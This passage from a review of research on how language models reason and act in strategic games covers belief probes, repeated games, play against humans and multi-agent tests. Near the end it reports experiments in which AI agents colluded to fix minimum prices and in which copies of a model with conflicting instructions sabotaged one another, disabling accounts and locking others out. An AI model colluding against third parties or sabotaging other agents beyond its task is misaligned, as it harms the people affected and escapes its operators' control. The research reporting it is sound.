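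The last round provides better evidence, because a player who contributes a token then loses 0.6 on balance and can't influence later play. Yet the 32-billion-parameter model contributed its usual amount in all but one setting, even when the prompt announced the final round. It may have been generous, since each token gives the other three players 1.2 between them. But the same model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more in games with no fixed end, which suggests that it responded to the type of game but ignored which round it was in.

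Teo's results are compatible with Zhang and Sarkar's because the two studies measured different things. Zhang and Sarkar told newer models to play as rational game theorists and think step by step, and in the first condition they also told them how deeply the opponent reasoned. Teo's prompts followed the instructions given to human players. A model may be able to reason nine steps ahead but take only one or two when the prompt doesn't call for more. Model size alone doesn't set the limit, since Qwen 3.6 did well in the described condition with fewer parameters than Teo's largest model. Teo notes that larger frontier models do defect in an announced last round.

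### Reading a belief from a model's internal state

A model may infer more about an opponent than it states. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) examined the internals of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

A language model processes its prompt in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every word or part of a word, and this list is the model's internal state at that point. A *linear probe* predicts a fact from such a list by multiplying each number by a fixed weight and adding the results. Researchers fit the weights on games where they know the fact, such as how often the opponent plays A, and then test the probe on new games. If it predicts well, the internal state contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

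A probe's good predictions don't show that the model uses the information, and the probe may do part of the inference itself. To check for the second problem, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the raw record of the game. It did almost as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent played each action, which requires little more than counting. But it did no better than chance at finding the game's equilibrium or the opponent's type, and the probe did clearly better on both, so the model must have done some of that inference.

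The researchers probed the models just before they chose an action, and separately asked them for their beliefs. The probes were more accurate in four of five tasks:

- how often an opponent played each of two actions
- the equilibrium of a game
- an opponent's card in a simple form of poker
- which player in a word game didn't know the secret word

The models' own answers were better in the fifth task, guessing the secret word, but for that task the researchers had to use a cruder method than a trained probe.

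The comparison somewhat favours the probes. For the repeated games, the probes, unlike the models, learned from 2,600 examples generated in the same way as the test games, so they could pick up which kinds of opponent were common.

The decoded beliefs became less accurate when a model had to combine several inferences. In the two larger models, the probes identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time when the two candidate types differed only in how often they played each action. Accuracy fell below 65% when the types behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds.

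The models' updating also got worse over time. In the earlier example, each R should triple Ann's odds that Bob is bold, whether she has watched him for one round or twenty. Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in a model's decoded odds with the change Bayes' rule required. In the repeated games, the correlation between the two fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. Llama's changes were about the right size at first but later too small. A model like this could be slow to adjust if Bob changed his policy.

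### From belief to action

To measure how well the models acted on their beliefs, Sobotka and colleagues calculated what the models would have earned by always choosing the best response to the decoded belief. Doing so would have raised the average payoff in about 95% of the repeated games.

The 95% figure includes small gains as well as large ones, so the size of the shortfall is more informative. Llama's choices earned only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random choice. In a stag hunt with a partner who plays R 80% of the time, that would mean earning about 19.4 euros instead of 21. Acting on the decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap, so Llama resembles agent A, which predicted well but chose poorly.

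Some of the loss came from a preference for the letter A, which had nothing to do with strategy. Llama often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled A, but a much lower and widely varying probability when it was labeled B. It still favored A when the researchers listed B first. Stating the belief about the opponent in the prompt reduced this bias but didn't consistently raise payoffs.

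The researchers also tried changing a model's belief directly. They shifted its internal state in the direction that the probe associated with a different opponent, then checked whether its choices moved towards those it made when it really faced that opponent. This happened in about 70% of the repeated games, compared with 50% by chance. The effect may be weak because the model makes little use of its belief, or because it uses a richer representation that the probe only partly captures.

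An agent can sometimes play well without identifying its opponent's type. The probes were worst at identifying the type when the candidate types differed in their payoffs, but Llama still chose the best response to the true type 94% of the time. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that Llama may have relied directly on the past moves and the payoff table.

In these tests, the three models had to answer with a single letter or line, without first writing out their reasoning. This may have considerably widened the gap between their beliefs and their actions.

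### How doubt turned into defection

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, followed a belief through a model's written reasoning. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B play 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, 50 against each of five fixed opponents. Each player scored 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scored 5 and the cooperator 0. Games lasted 30 rounds, but in the prompt they told the model that each round had a 70% chance of being followed by another, and they showed it only the last ten rounds.

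The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it which of the five types it faced and what it would do. They recorded the probability it gave each answer.

| Opponent | Correct identification, before → after reasoning | Probability of the best action, before → after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.02 → 0.88 | 0.27 → 0.83 |
| Always defects | 0.91 → 0.96 | 0.34 → 0.94 |
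| Chooses at random | 0.00 → 0.26 | 0.32 → 0.87 |
| Grim trigger | 0.10 → 0.21 | 0.41 → 0.88 |
| Tit for tat | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.71 → 0.35 |

The model tended to defect when it was unsure which opponent it faced. This was harmless against the random player, because defecting earns 3 points per round on average and cooperating earns 1.5. Defecting is also best against opponents who always cooperate or always defect, so confusing these three opponents with one another didn't lower the model's score.

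Against tit for tat, the same habit was costly. With a 70% chance of each further round, always cooperating is worth 10 in total and always defecting about 7.3. After both players have defected for ten rounds, the visible record looks the same as a record against someone who always defects. The model can learn more only by cooperating once:

- If the opponent plays tit for tat, the test raises the expected total from 3.3 to 7.
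- If the opponent always defects, the test lowers it from 3.3 to 2.3.

The test is therefore worth making if the model gives tit for tat a probability above about 21%. But the model's probability of defecting rose from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the last ten, while the probability it gave to the true type fell from 0.56 to 0.43.

The high score against grim trigger is misleading. Once the model has defected, grim trigger defects in every later round, so further defection is the best reply and counts as optimal. The serious mistake was the earlier defection that triggered this punishment.

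The written reasoning shows how the model reached some of its wrong conclusions. In 94.6% of the rounds against tit for tat that ended with the wrong type, it had named the right one earlier and then switched. In one round, it identified tit for tat, then reread an old defection of its own and rejected that answer. The model expressed confusion less often as a game went on, even when its belief was wrong, and it seldom returned to a type it had rejected. The ten-round window accounts for some of this, because several types can fit the same ten rounds. The study covers only one fairly small model.

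### Play against rule-based programs

Playing against programs that follow simple rules directly tests whether a model can find and exploit a pattern. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, had six models play rock-paper-scissors against two such programs. Each program follows its rule 80% of the time after a win or a loss, and chooses at random after a tie. The first program's rule is to repeat its move after a win and, after a loss, to switch to the move that beats its previous one. The second program's rule is to repeat its move after a loss and, after a win, to switch to the move that its previous one beats.

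| Average lead in wins | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| People | +2.0 | +6.4 |
| Six language models | +4.5 | −6.4 |

A player who knew either rule could expect to finish about 30 wins ahead over the 50 rounds the models played, so even their better result was far below what was possible. Random play would have broken even on average, so the models lost to the second program because their own habits made its rule effective against them. After a loss to either program, they tended to switch to the move that their previous move beats, whereas people changed their habits to suit the opponent.

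Models trained to reason had no clear advantage. DeepSeek-R1 finished 20 wins behind the second program, while Claude 3.7 finished slightly ahead. Each model played each program only three times, so small differences between models mean little. The models, which also included GPT-4o and o1, date from 2024 and early 2025.

### What changes with newer models

Newer models have reversed the earlier result for rock-paper-scissors. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared frontier models with 411 people who had played against 15 programs of varying complexity. Without extra software, the models won more often than the people and beat more complex programs. The study attributes this to the language models' more sophisticated modeling of their opponents. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) describes a test that combines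 inference with depth of reasoning, in which a model plays 40 rounds against an algorithm set to a given reasoning level.

Sobotka and colleagues repeated some of their tests on GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They could compare only stated beliefs, because outsiders cannot access these models' internal states. GPT-5 and Sonnet, which could reason in writing before they answered, generally stated more accurate beliefs than the open models and showed little preference for particular letters. They also did better, not worse, when the opponent's type depended on the colour of the round. Their updating still got worse during a game, but more slowly.

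The researchers ran the payoff test only on GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without written reasoning. Acting on its stated belief would have raised its payoff in 8.5% of trials with two actions, so it showed little of the large gap found in the open models. With a third action, the figure rose to 28.1%.

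## How language-model agents behave in mixed populations

An agent often doesn't know what kind of player it faces. Bob may be a copy of Ann, a different model, a person, or a person who asks a model what to do. A *mixed population* contains several of these kinds, and an agent that joins one has to estimate its make-up as well as each player's next move.

Suppose, with invented figures, that language models play R in the stag hunt 90% of the time and people play it 40% of the time. If 60% of Ann's possible partners are models, her q is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7, so R earns her 19 euros on average and L earns 16.5. If fewer than 40% were models, q would fall below 0.6 and she should play L. If each partner had a reliable label, she could play R with models, for an average of 23 euros, and L with people, for 18. Her overall average would be 21 euros, so the label is worth 2 euros to her.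 It ends her structural uncertainty about what kind of player Bob is, but she still doesn't know what he will do.

Such labels can be wrong. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) recruited 301 people online for *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* and took precautions in case participants gave the task to a language model. They disabled copying and pasting, alerted anyone who switched tabs, and hid instructions in the page.

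Two instances of one model may have different prompts, so calling them copies can also mislead. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had three models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games in English and Vietnamese. The language sometimes affected play as much as the choice of model did. They varied the payoffs and the language but not the uncertainty about other players, which was present throughout.

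### Similar by training or by choice

Two models may make similar choices because they learned from similar text, or because each works out that matching will be rewarded. Ballestero and colleagues separated these causes with 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a month. In one condition, any valid answer was acceptable. In the others, participants earned a reward only if their answer matched another participant's, or only if it differed. They asked 16 models each question 50 times per condition.

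In the first condition, no one else's answer matters, so any agreement comes from shared habits. Adding rewards introduces strategic uncertainty, or uncertainty about what others will answer, and the change in agreement measures the response to it. The table shows how often two independent answers were the same.

| Pair | Any valid answer | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
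| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |

Models agreed more than people in every column, but they also responded to the rewards. When asked for a positive number, they answered "1" 5.8% of the time if any number would do and 78.8% of the time if matching was rewarded. They switched from their usual answers to one that stands out as an obvious choice for matching.

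The reward for differing cut agreement by 71% between people, by 78% between different models and by 53% between copies. Proportionally, different models responded about as strongly as people, though they agreed more often to begin with. Copies also have the problem that they draw their answers from the same probabilities. If those probabilities are p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on, two copies match with probability p<sub>1</sub>² + p<sub>2</sub>² + …. For example, a model that names one colour half the time and five others 10% of the time each will match its copy 30% of the time.

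In their written reasoning, most models looked for an obscure answer when they were rewarded for differing, which may explain why they did badly. Choosing an obscure answer works when the other player reasons differently, but a copy is likely to find the same one. Gemma 3 27B matched its copy 93% of the time. Randomising works better, since two copies that each pick at random from 100 equally likely answers match only 1% of the time.

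Most models could have given different answers from their copies. When Ballestero and colleagues asked them to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies matched only 12% of the time. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, also reduced matching, but it did so in all three conditions and therefore made it harder to coordinate on the same answer.

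The prompts with rewards told models to think thoroughly, while the prompt without a reward did not, and this difference affects how much of the similarity counts as habit. Adding the instruction to the prompt without a reward lowered agreement between copies from 57% to 45% in the 14 models still available. Measured against the 45% baseline, the reward for matching would have a larger effect and the reward for differing a smaller one.

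Similar choices can lead to worse results even when each is sensible by itself. In an example from Ballestero and colleagues, two firms use AI agents to screen job applicants, and each agent can study either CVs or cover letters, which are equally informative. When the agents study different sources, 73% of the people hired are highly productive, but the share falls to 69% when both study the same source, because they make the same mistakes.

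### When a model learns who its opponent is

In those experiments, the prompts with rewards described the other player as another language model. In a follow-up, Ballestero and colleagues instead described the other player as an identical copy or as "another person". Models told about a copy matched 1.7 percentage points more often when matching was rewarded, and 2.0 points less often when differing was rewarded. With "another person", matching rose by 0.9 points (not significant) when it was rewarded and by 1.2 points when it wasn't.

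The models considered the new information in their reasoning, so the small effects don't mean they overlooked it. The researchers still scored each answer against another run of the same model, so although the test varied what models believed about the other player, it can't show how well a model coordinates with real people.

The opponents' stated identity made a much larger difference in the guessing game, where the target is two thirds of the average. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, told 28 models that their opponents were humans, other AI models, or "AI models like you". Each model played 50 times in each condition, with no real opponents.

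Twenty-one of the models guessed significantly lower against AI than against humans. The median guess across these models was 20 against humans and 0 against both kinds of AI. The other seven, mostly older or smaller, made no clear distinction or showed an odd pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, typically guessed 50 regardless of the opponents.

A guess of about 20 works well against people, since the first guesses in Nagel's classroom put the target near 24. Against AI models, a guess of 0 is slightly too low, because not every model chose it. The 21 models averaged 5.4 when playing against other models, so the target in a group of these models would have been 3.6.

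Kim interprets the pattern as self-awareness and concludes that these models rank themselves as more rational than other AIs, and other AIs as more rational than humans. The ranking of other AIs above humans is well supported, but the models' ranking of themselves above other AIs depends on a small difference. The median guess was lower for "AI models like you" than for other AIs in only eight of the 21 models, though in twelve of the other 13 the median was already 0, so it could not go lower.

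A simpler explanation than self-awareness is that models may have learned from text that computers are logical, and "like you" may just strengthen that cue. A model that reasoned about facing exact copies would have no special reason to choose 0, because copies that all name the same number tie, whatever the number is.

The two studies' results probably differ because they used different games. In the guessing game, the best number depends on how deeply the opponents reason, so information about who they are should change it. In the naming game, an answer such as 1 may stand out to both people and models, so the same information gives little reason to choose differently.

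### How people play against models

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) ran a similar test on people. In 2024, 72 students played the guessing game in groups of three for a prize of £3, first with two other students and later with ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess was 29 against students and 23 against the models. The share of students who chose 0 rose from 4.2% against students to 15.3% against the models.

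Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said the models could reason their way to it. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone would share the prize. Both models, which were early versions, had chosen 50. With two opponents at 50, any guess below 50 wins outright, so the students still won despite their mistaken belief.

Every student played against people first, so some of the drop may come from practice. In one session, the game against people was also the first task. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left that session out, the difference in averages fell from 6 to 4.1 and was no longer significant.

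People hardly adjusted in a different game. In a *Colonel Blotto* game, two players each divide a fixed budget among several contests, and whoever commits more to a contest wins it. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran three tournaments of a version where each player divides 100 campaign trips among nine states and needs a majority of the states to win. The first tournament had only human entries, the second added one entry from each of several language models, and the third had 207 human and 207 model entries. Every entry played every other one.

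The most common human plan was to compete hard for five states and send only a few trips to the other four. This plan made up 55% of human entries in the first tournament, 50% in the second and 48% in the third. The researchers suggest that people based their choices on the rules rather than on who their opponents were.

People may also have kept the same plan because they had little to gain by changing. The same kind of plan did best in all three tournaments, and one allocation came first, first and fourth. Volunteers also filled in all three entries on one form, mainly for the chance of winning a book, so some may simply have repeated themselves.

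Both experiments varied the opponents' identity in games where people couldn't learn about their opponents. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where they can. The 234 participants played seven games, each with a new partner. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Mutual cooperation earned each player 30 points, and mutual defection earned each 17. If only one player defected, the defector got 37 points and the cooperator got none.

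| Partner | Chat | How often participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% |
| Another person | Before every round | about 77% |

Without chat, GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation almost every time, but participants did so only about half to two thirds of the time. The researchers estimate that 40% of participants in this group always defected. Always defecting reduced their earnings, because GPT-5.2's play mostly resembled tit for tat. Cooperating throughout with a tit-for-tat partner earns 150 points over the expected five rounds, while always defecting earns 105, a difference worth £3.60.

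One chat was therefore enough to remove an unfounded doubt. Later chats added almost nothing, probably because GPT-5.2 usually kept cooperating and rarely gave people a reason to renegotiate.

The gap of about 8 points between partners is less certain, because it was only borderline significant over all seven games and not significant in the last three. The estimated strategies differed more clearly. About 40% of participants played tit for tat with a person and almost none did with the AI, while 15% cooperated unconditionally with a person and 40% did with the AI. But these two strategies produce the same moves unless someone defects, so the estimates depend on the few games in which someone did.

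Anwar and Georgalos ran the groups at two universities. The students who played with a person or without chat were in Birmingham, and the others were in Lancaster. Differences between the universities are probably too small to explain the effect of chat, but they might explain a gap of 8 points. The study also had no group of human pairs without chat, so it can't show whether people trust a silent AI less than a silent person.

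The three experiments suggest that people respond to knowing an opponent is a language model when this changes both what they expect it to do and their own best action. Students who expected deep reasoning from the model had a reason to guess lower. In the Blotto game, knowing that an opponent is a language model doesn't help a player predict which states it will neglect. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner's messages and moves soon become better evidence of how it will play than the label is.

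### Comparing the strategies of people and models

Human entries took all of the top ten places in each Blotto tournament. In the third tournament, they won an average of 4.63 states per match, and the models' entries won 4.37. Over a quarter of the models' entries split their trips almost equally among the states, compared with 7% of human entries. An equal split loses to any entry that gives up one state and adds a trip to each of the others.

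The language models' scores varied widely. The published scores imply that human entries averaged about 238 points out of a possible 413. Gemini 2.5 Pro (294), Grok 4 (291), GPT-5 (277) and o3 (268) all had higher averages than that. Weaker models, some of which scored below 100, brought down the models' overall average. Dagaev and colleagues are right that people won, but an agent that expects every language model to play badly would be wrong about the strongest ones.

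As the previous section reported, frontier models exploited predictable computer opponents better than people did in repeated rock-paper-scissors. To find out why, *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a short program to improve its score. In this study, a program scored well if it accurately predicted a player's next move and was easy to read.

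The simple programs that best described how people and Gemini 2.5 Pro played had a similar structure. Both learned the value of the three moves from results and kept a model of the opponent. Gemini's program had the more elaborate opponent model and also learned from what the unchosen moves would have earned. These programs describe behaviour and may not correspond to what happens inside a person or a language model. The experiment varied strategic uncertainty by changing the complexity of the opponents, but it didn't vary whether the opponent was a person or a machine.

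*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviews fifteen studies that compare people with language models in games. Models were usually fairer than people in bargaining and more cooperative in social dilemmas, and their guesses in the guessing game were closer to equilibrium. In one study of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. Models did worse than people in a game where two players must coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

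The review is better evidence for the direction of these differences than for their size, because Teo could rarely extract sizes from the published abstracts. Many of the studies took their human figures from older experiments, and two entries in the review's table have no human group at all. Most of the models are also several generations old. An agent could use these patterns as a first guess about an unfamiliar model, but it should revise that guess quickly once it sees the model play.

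### Groups of agents

Several projects have moved from studying pairs of agents to studying larger populations. In 2025, Richard Willis and colleagues had language models write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, then simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. They varied the mix of opponents each strategy met. Whether aggressive or cooperative strategies did better depended on which model had written them.

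The Concordia contest, held at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, tested language-model agents in unfamiliar social situations such as negotiations. The agents had the most trouble when they needed to persuade others or enforce a norm. Every task involved uncertainty about partners, but the contest did not isolate its effect.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of Claude agents, most of them copies of a single model. The agents often made the same choice at the same moment. When 30 of them started work on a computer game together, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another test, agents had to share a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Many started submitting requests automatically, up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted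 117.

The queue is like a large entry game, in which each agent does best by holding back when the others enter. An agent that expects varied opponents will underestimate how many of them will make the same choice it does.

Similarity can also help agents at other people's expense. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game, gave each the same costs and told it to maximise its own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. When they didn't, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. This resembles what happened with the petrol stations, except that these agents could also explain their plans to each other.

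In most of these tests, the agents were uncertain about one another, but the researchers did not vary that uncertainty. One exception measured how agents respond to a source that may be lying. An agent had to choose routes it couldn't observe, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a rate the researchers varied, and nobody warned the agent. Because the reports overlapped, the agent could identify the liar by noticing contradictions. As the lying increased, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

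Trusting the majority too much is also a problem. In another test, four agents had to choose between two options. The facts known to all four pointed to the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own that together favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for other models. A single agent given all the facts was almost always right, so the difficulty was in sharing and weighing the evidence. An agent that became more suspicious might do better with the lying scout but worse here, where it needs to believe a lone colleague.

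The most serious failures came from uncertainty about other agents' goals. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, so their instructions conflicted. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Each was only following its own instruction, but they soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage one another, for instance by disabling accounts.

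All the models tested made this mistake, but some corrected it. Each model had 120 runs. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, although in some of these one agent had first locked the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The successful agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions, and often asked a person to step in. Every run included the conflict, so the experiment doesn't show whether telling the agents about each other's instructions at the start would have prevented it.

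### One shared agent or one for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, came closer to isolating the harm from having several decision makers. They wrote 77 scenarios in which users compete for a shared resource, and tested up to five models. In one arrangement, a single agent served all the users and made every decision, so it had no uncertainty about other agents. In the others, each user had a separate agent, with or without a way to send messages.

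In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. The table shows the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One shared agent | 64% | 32% |
| One agent each, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent each, without messages | 7% | 2% |

Messages helped but closed less than half of the gap. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead agent to direct the others improved results at every team size. In a related setting, where four agents competed to get code approved before a deadline, Opus 5 teams did about as well as teams with a lead once every agent knew the official order of priority. The agents could do the work but had lacked a shared rule for deciding whose work came first.

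The shared agent also has the advantage of knowing more about the world, because it receives every user's request. A clinic setting helps to separate the two advantages. Urgent patients contacted a fully booked clinic, and an agent succeeded if it booked the patient in time and found a new appointment for whoever had to move. In half the scenarios, a single call gave all the facts about a patient's urgency. In the other half, the facts arrived over two to five calls, so different agents could hold different facts. The table shows by how many percentage points the teams with messages trailed the shared agent.

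| Model | Facts in one call | Facts spread over several calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 4.0 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0.3 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 9.6 | 8.4 |

For Sonnet 5 and the two GPT models, most of the gap appeared only when the facts were scattered, so their main difficulty was incomplete information about the patients. Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-max trailed by about the same amount whether or not the facts were scattered. In 80% of the scattered-fact cases where Opus 5 teams failed to get the patient a timely appointment, some agent had all the facts by the end.

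Better predictions of other agents might not have helped much here. Opus 5 agents often booked urgent patients for a later day because they were reluctant to move someone else's appointment. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call. With these instructions, the success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. The shared agent had reached 84.3% without them.

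In the last setting, personal assistants placed a group order or made a group booking, and one user had a special request. The shared agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams. In at least 94% of the completed team runs, the agent that finalised the order had been sent the request, but it had the message in view in only 47% to 67% of them. It had often committed before the message arrived.

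The researchers reran the failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of the reruns with the check, compared with 46% without it, and Sonnet 5 teams in 62%, compared with 30%. Much of the problem was that the agents acted before reading what the others had already told them. A developer who saw only the ignored requests might have concluded that the agents misjudged what other users wanted, and tried to improve their models of one another.
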